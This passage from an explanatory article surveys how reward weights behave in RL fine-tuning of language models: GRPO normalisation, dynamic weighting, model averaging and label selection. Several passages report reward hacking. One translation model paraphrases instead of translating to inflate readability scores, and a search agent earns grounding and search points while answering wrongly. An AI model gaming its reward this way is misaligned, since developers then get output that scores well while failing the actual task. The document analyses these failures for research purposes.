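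average reward − β × drift,

where the drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved. For a weighted-sum reward R, the optimal model gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(R/β).

Suppose a model can answer a question at length, with a 90% chance of being right, or briefly, with an 80% chance. Accuracy has a weight of 1 and brevity a weight of w. The starting model answers briefly 10% of the time, and β = 0.1.

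| w | Brief answers, no drift penalty | Brief answers, with drift penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0% | 6% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 23% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 86% |

The penalty turns the jump at w = 0.1 into a gradual change, as the bonus for unpredictability did for the robot. It also makes the overall size of the weights matter. If the developer starts at w = 0.2 and doubles both weights, the share of brief answers rises from 23% to 45%, although the ratio between the weights stays the same.

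Training usually ends well before reaching this optimum, so the weights also affect which reward the model learns first. Liu and colleagues, for example, stopped after 100 updates on one task and 500 on another.

### How training algorithms alter the weights

A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write several responses to each prompt. It calculates each response's advantage by adding up the response's weighted rewards, subtracting the group's average total and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's totals. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

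Dividing the total by a single number changes the size of the update but not the ratio between the weights. In an example from *CorrGRPO* (2026), one reward on a large scale accounts for about 91% of the total variance, so it largely determines the size of the update for all the rewards.

Adding rewards on different scales also brings back the problem of units. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability scores varied more, and GRPO mostly raised those. One model's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, it paraphrased the sentence in simple English instead of translating it into Japanese, and scored 0.99 for readability. A separate language model used as a judge preferred the trained model's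 translations to the starting model's only 36% of the time.

Ichihara and colleagues fixed this by normalising each reward separately before adding them, which raised that figure to 69%. Liu and colleagues also normalise rewards separately, but for a different reason. In a group of two responses with two yes-or-no rewards, GRPO gives the better response the same advantage whether it wins on one reward or both. With separate normalisation, winning on both gives it twice the advantage of winning on one.

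However, this changes what the weights mean. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo et al., 2026) shows that the model is effectively trained with each weight divided by the standard deviation of its reward. A weight of 1 on accuracy then applies to one standard deviation of accuracy among the model's current responses, rather than to one correct answer.

Suppose the delivery robot's learning algorithm normalises parcels and collisions separately over many shifts, and both have a weight of 1. When the robot takes the fast way on half its shifts and the slow way on the rest, the standard deviations are 15 parcels and 0.97 collisions, so a collision counts as about 15 parcels. When it takes the fast way on 90% of shifts, the standard deviations are 9 parcels and 1.08 collisions, so a collision counts as about 8 parcels. The penalty almost halves because the robot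 drives fast more often. Swing weighting also ties weights to a range of outcomes, but the designer knows that range.

Correlation between rewards also changes their relative influence. In Olaleye and colleagues' experiments on using software tools, the model could earn the smaller rewards, such as the one for format, only if its accuracy score was positive. The rewards therefore tended to rise and fall together, and adding them counted their shared variation more than once. For two rewards weighted 1 and 0.5, the measured correlation reduces the ratio of their influence from the intended 2:1 to about 1.4:1.

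Whether this needs correcting depends on what the developer wanted to weight. If she meant the raw rewards, no correction is needed. If she meant that a weight of 0.3 on length shouldn't have more effect just because length is correlated with accuracy, the algorithm has to separate the two first. Olaleye and colleagues mention a third meaning, in which the weight sets how closely the total tracks each reward, and this would need a different correction.

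They tested a correction for the second meaning. With three or four rewards, it raised the training reward by almost 4% compared with Liu and colleagues' method, but accuracy on new questions was slightly lower. The correction can also turn a positive weight negative. With weights of 1 and 0.3, this happens to the smaller weight once the correlation between the two rewards exceeds 0.55. In a maths test where the two rewards were nearly identical, the model trained with the correction learned to break the required format, and its format score fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

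Even changing the weights may have little effect. Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correct answers at 1 and lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5. On a hard maths test, the share of over-long answers moved by at most 1.3 percentage points, and not always upwards. The share clearly rose only when the length weight was 0.25. They attribute this to a difference in difficulty, since models learn to keep answers short much faster than they learn to solve hard problems. A wide weight region would also explain it. If the model can meet the length limit with little loss of accuracy, weights of 0.5, 0.75 and 1 are all high enough to make it do so.

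Changing the basis function worked better. When only correct short answers received the length reward, accuracy on that test rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and the share of over-long answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. With this change, lowering the weight on length steadily increased that share.

### Weights that change during training

Some algorithms adjust the weights as the model learns. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to solve maths problems, rewarding accuracy, conciseness and clarity. At each update, their algorithm calculates each objective's gradient, the direction to change the model's parameters to raise that objective fastest. An objective gains weight if its gradient is large, which suggests the model still has a lot to learn about that objective, and if the gradient points the same way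 as the others.

The influence of objective i is the inner product of its gradient with the sum of all the gradients. The algorithm multiplies each weight by e^(τ × influence), where τ controls how fast the weights change, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose the gradients for accuracy and clarity have length 1 and an inner product of 0.5, while the gradient for conciseness has length 0.5 and is at right angles to both. The influences are then 1.5, 1.5 and 0.25. With τ = 0.1, one update changes the weights from 1/3 each to 0.347, 0.347 and 0.306.

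In the experiment, the weight on conciseness soon settled near 0.2. Most of the weight it lost shifted to accuracy, whose weight kept growing. The table compares this run with three sets of fixed weights, all using GRPO and the same 8-billion-parameter model. Each row is an average over the Pareto-optimal versions of the model saved during training.

| Weights on accuracy, conciseness, clarity | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Clarity |
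|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 83.6% | 831 | 0.948 |
| Equal | 83.0% | 861 | 0.960 |
| 0.25, 0.375, 0.375 | 83.5% | 842 | 0.950 |
| Adjusted during training | 83.6% | 650 | 0.980 |

The adjusted weights gave much shorter answers without losing accuracy. With a second training algorithm, they were better on accuracy, length and clarity. With a third, they were better on length and clarity but one percentage point less accurate than the best fixed weights.

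With fixed weights, halving the weight on accuracy and raising the other two made almost no difference, and the answers even became slightly longer. Training settings seem to have mattered more. In another experiment in the same paper, which kept the learning rate constant, fixed weights of 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375 gave 83.7% accuracy, 650 tokens and a clarity score of 0.970. These results nearly match those from the adjusted weights, so the advantage of adjusting the weights may depend on the other training settings.

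The final weight of 0.2 on conciseness is weak evidence of anyone's values. Lu and colleagues designed this method for cases where nobody has stated a preference, and the weight fell because the model learned conciseness quickly. The trade-off between conciseness and accuracy can also change during training. At the start, one concise answer made up for one wrong answer. If the weight on accuracy had reached 0.5 when the weight on conciseness was 0.2, it would have taken two and a half concise answers. The developer expresses her preferences when she chooses the three objectives and their scoring rules, and again when she picks one of the saved models.

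Lu and colleagues left out the drift penalty because their derivation works only if the total is a plain weighted sum. They found that their methods helped little with two other models, for which shorter answers were consistently less accurate. In those cases, somebody has to decide how much accuracy to give up for shorter answers.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, use a simpler rule. They multiply each reward's weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the reward's average as a fraction of its possible range and γ controls the strength of the adjustment. If format is at 95% and correctness at 40%, with equal weights and γ = 1, correctness gets 12 times the weight of format. The rule produced better correctness than Liu and colleagues' method in 12 of 15 comparisons.

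This is sensible for format but would be worrying for harmlessness. A model that is harmless 99% of the time would have only 1% of the original weight left on harmlessness, even if the developer cared about harmlessness most. The weight would recover only after the model became more harmful. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee that the model keeps what it has already learned.

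### Reward without correct answers

In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes a weighted sum of rewards that failed. Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a collection of documents. The reward had five terms: overlap with the correct answer, a bonus for "grounding" (using words from the retrieved passages), and penalties for the number of searches, repeated searches and badly formed search commands. The agent could do well on every term except overlap even when its answer was wrong.

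At step 500, the agent's answers to held-out questions exactly matched the correct ones 26.8% of the time. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50 and grounding to about 88%, but exact matches had fallen to 19.9%. Training collapsed at step 1,302, with responses reaching the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, and training collapsed again at step 1,416.

Verma argues that changing the weights would only have led to a different exploit, because the agent could always earn some mixture of behavioural points without answering correctly. This is partly right. Suppose one version of the agent answers 27% of questions correctly and grounds half its answers, while another answers 20% correctly and grounds 88%. If grounding has weight w relative to correctness and the other terms are equal, the second version scores higher when w is above about 0.18. A lower weight would therefore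 remove this exploit, but it would also give the agent less reason to use what it finds. The developer would need to know both versions' results to find the threshold. When Verma dropped all four behavioural terms, the agent made many pointless searches and training collapsed.

The remedy was to multiply the behavioural terms by a factor that depends on correctness. The factor is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for one with half the possible overlap, and 0.73 for a fully correct one. In the example above, if correct answers are grounded as often as the rest, the second version now scores higher only when w is above about 2.3. Liu and colleagues' conditional length reward also puts the condition inside the basis function, so that the weighted sum reflects it. However, if the agent almost never answers correctly, the factor stays near zero and the agent learns very little from the behavioural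 terms.

The account is useful because it reports failures, but its measurements are not very reliable. Two evaluations of a later agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave average scores of 30.8% and 23.1%. Verma has not resolved this 7.7-point discrepancy, which is larger than the 6.9-point fall between steps 500 and 1,000. Verma also tried four versions of normalising the five terms separately, and attributes their lack of success to correlations between the terms. But one version crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory, so these attempts are weak evidence against separate normalisation.

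### Averaging models instead of retraining

*Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to offer many trade-offs without training a model for each. The method trains one model per reward, all from the same starting model, and then averages their parameters, the numbers inside the networks. A user who wants more of one quality gives the model trained for it more weight in the average.

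Alternating between two policies always gives average rewards on the straight line between theirs. Averaging their parameters produces a new policy, which could do better or worse than that. Rame and colleagues assumed that the new policy would do at least as well on every reward, and that the averaged models would be Pareto-optimal. They proved that this holds approximately in a simplified case where each reward falls with the square of the distance from its best parameters.

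For example, if a model has one parameter θ and the rewards are −4(θ − 1)² and −(θ + 1)², the two specialised models have θ = 1 and θ = −1. Their average, θ = 0, scores −4 and −1 on the two rewards, while using each model half the time would average −8 and −2. But if the rewards have equal weights, the best θ is 0.6, a mixture of 80% of the first model and 20% of the second. The mixing shares are therefore not the same as the reward weights, and the developer has to test each mixture to see what it does, though testing takes much less computation than training.

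In Rame and colleagues' experiments on summarising text, averaging two models gave a range of trade-offs similar to that from many separate training runs. Later researchers have found weaknesses in this method and modified it. *Merge and Guide* (2025) gives an example where averaging models trained on mixtures of the rewards comes much closer to the optimum than averaging models trained on single rewards. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) proposes merging the single-reward models repeatedly during training so they don't drift too far apart. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) treats interference between the merged parameters as a central problem and trains each model on a mixture of data to make the models more compatible.

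Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, compared averaging with direct training. They used MODPO, which trains a model on pairs of responses and uses a weight to balance two objectives. They trained models for helpfulness and harmlessness at weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, then tried to match models trained at the weights in between. Averaging the two neighbouring models helped, and so did using the nearest one, but neither consistently matched direct training. Each weight had only one training run, so some of the mismatch may be due to chance.

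### Which comparisons to label

Learned rewards and methods like MODPO require people to compare responses, and each extra objective requires its own judgements. Vu and colleagues reduce the number of judgements needed by choosing which pair of responses to label and for which objective. Their algorithm selects labels that would change the model most. It multiplies two numbers: the gap between the model's current preference and an estimate of the preference under the objective, and a measure of how much the resulting update would differ from earlier ones for that objective.

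Suppose the model prefers response A to response B with probability 0.8. The algorithm estimates that a judge of helpfulness would prefer A with probability 0.85, and a judge of harmlessness with probability 0.2. These estimates differ from the model's probability by 0.05 and 0.6, so if both updates are equally new, the algorithm selects a question about harmlessness.

With 1,800 labels per training run, this method achieved the highest average reward in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets. The gain was clear in one case with two objectives, where the average was 10.72, compared with 9.37 when questions were chosen at random. With four or five objectives, the gains were small. The labels came from reward models, which may be more consistent than human judges.

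Other researchers remove pairs on which the objectives disagree because they consider them harmful to training. When Vu and colleagues did this, the average reward fell in all nine cases. The model's current ranking of such a pair cannot match both objectives' labels, so at least one label gives it new information. However, the labels don't specify how much weight each objective should get. In each round's update, the training algorithm gives equal weight to every objective that has new labels and no weight to the others.

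### Which earlier results still apply

Re-scoring a trained model under new weights works as it did for the robot. If the developer uses a drift penalty, the drift is one more number that doesn't depend on the weights.

In theory, raising a reward's weight still cannot lower the optimal model's average score on that reward if the other weights and β stay fixed, because the drift terms cancel when the two inequalities are added. But this guarantee assumes raw rewards and fully trained models. When the algorithm normalises each reward separately, a change in the standard deviations can offset a change in the weights. Short training runs can also produce exceptions, as Liu and colleagues' results on length suggest.

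Few experiments have tested whether trained language models change abruptly at particular weights. With a drift penalty, the optimal model changes continuously as the weights change, so Xu's policy-cliff proof does not apply. Actual training might still produce jumps. Liu and colleagues tried only four weights on length, too few to distinguish a jump from a steep but gradual change.

Tsoi and Dönmez tested whether a developer can predict if two objectives will conflict before training a model to balance them. They counted how often the objectives favoured different responses in the training data, and checked whether the starting model's better answers on one objective were also better on the other. With human labels, both measures predicted the clearest cases well. Helpfulness and correctness favoured different responses in only 3% of pairs, and training improved both at every weight. For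 helpfulness and brevity the figure was 77%, and no weight improved both.

The same measures failed on a dataset labelled by GPT-4. Based on them, helpfulness and truthfulness should have improved together, but the truthfulness score fell at every weight. The trained models had begun to write long, repetitive answers. Blocking repetition during generation, without retraining the models, raised the scores substantially. Part of the apparent conflict between the objectives therefore came from how the models generated text.
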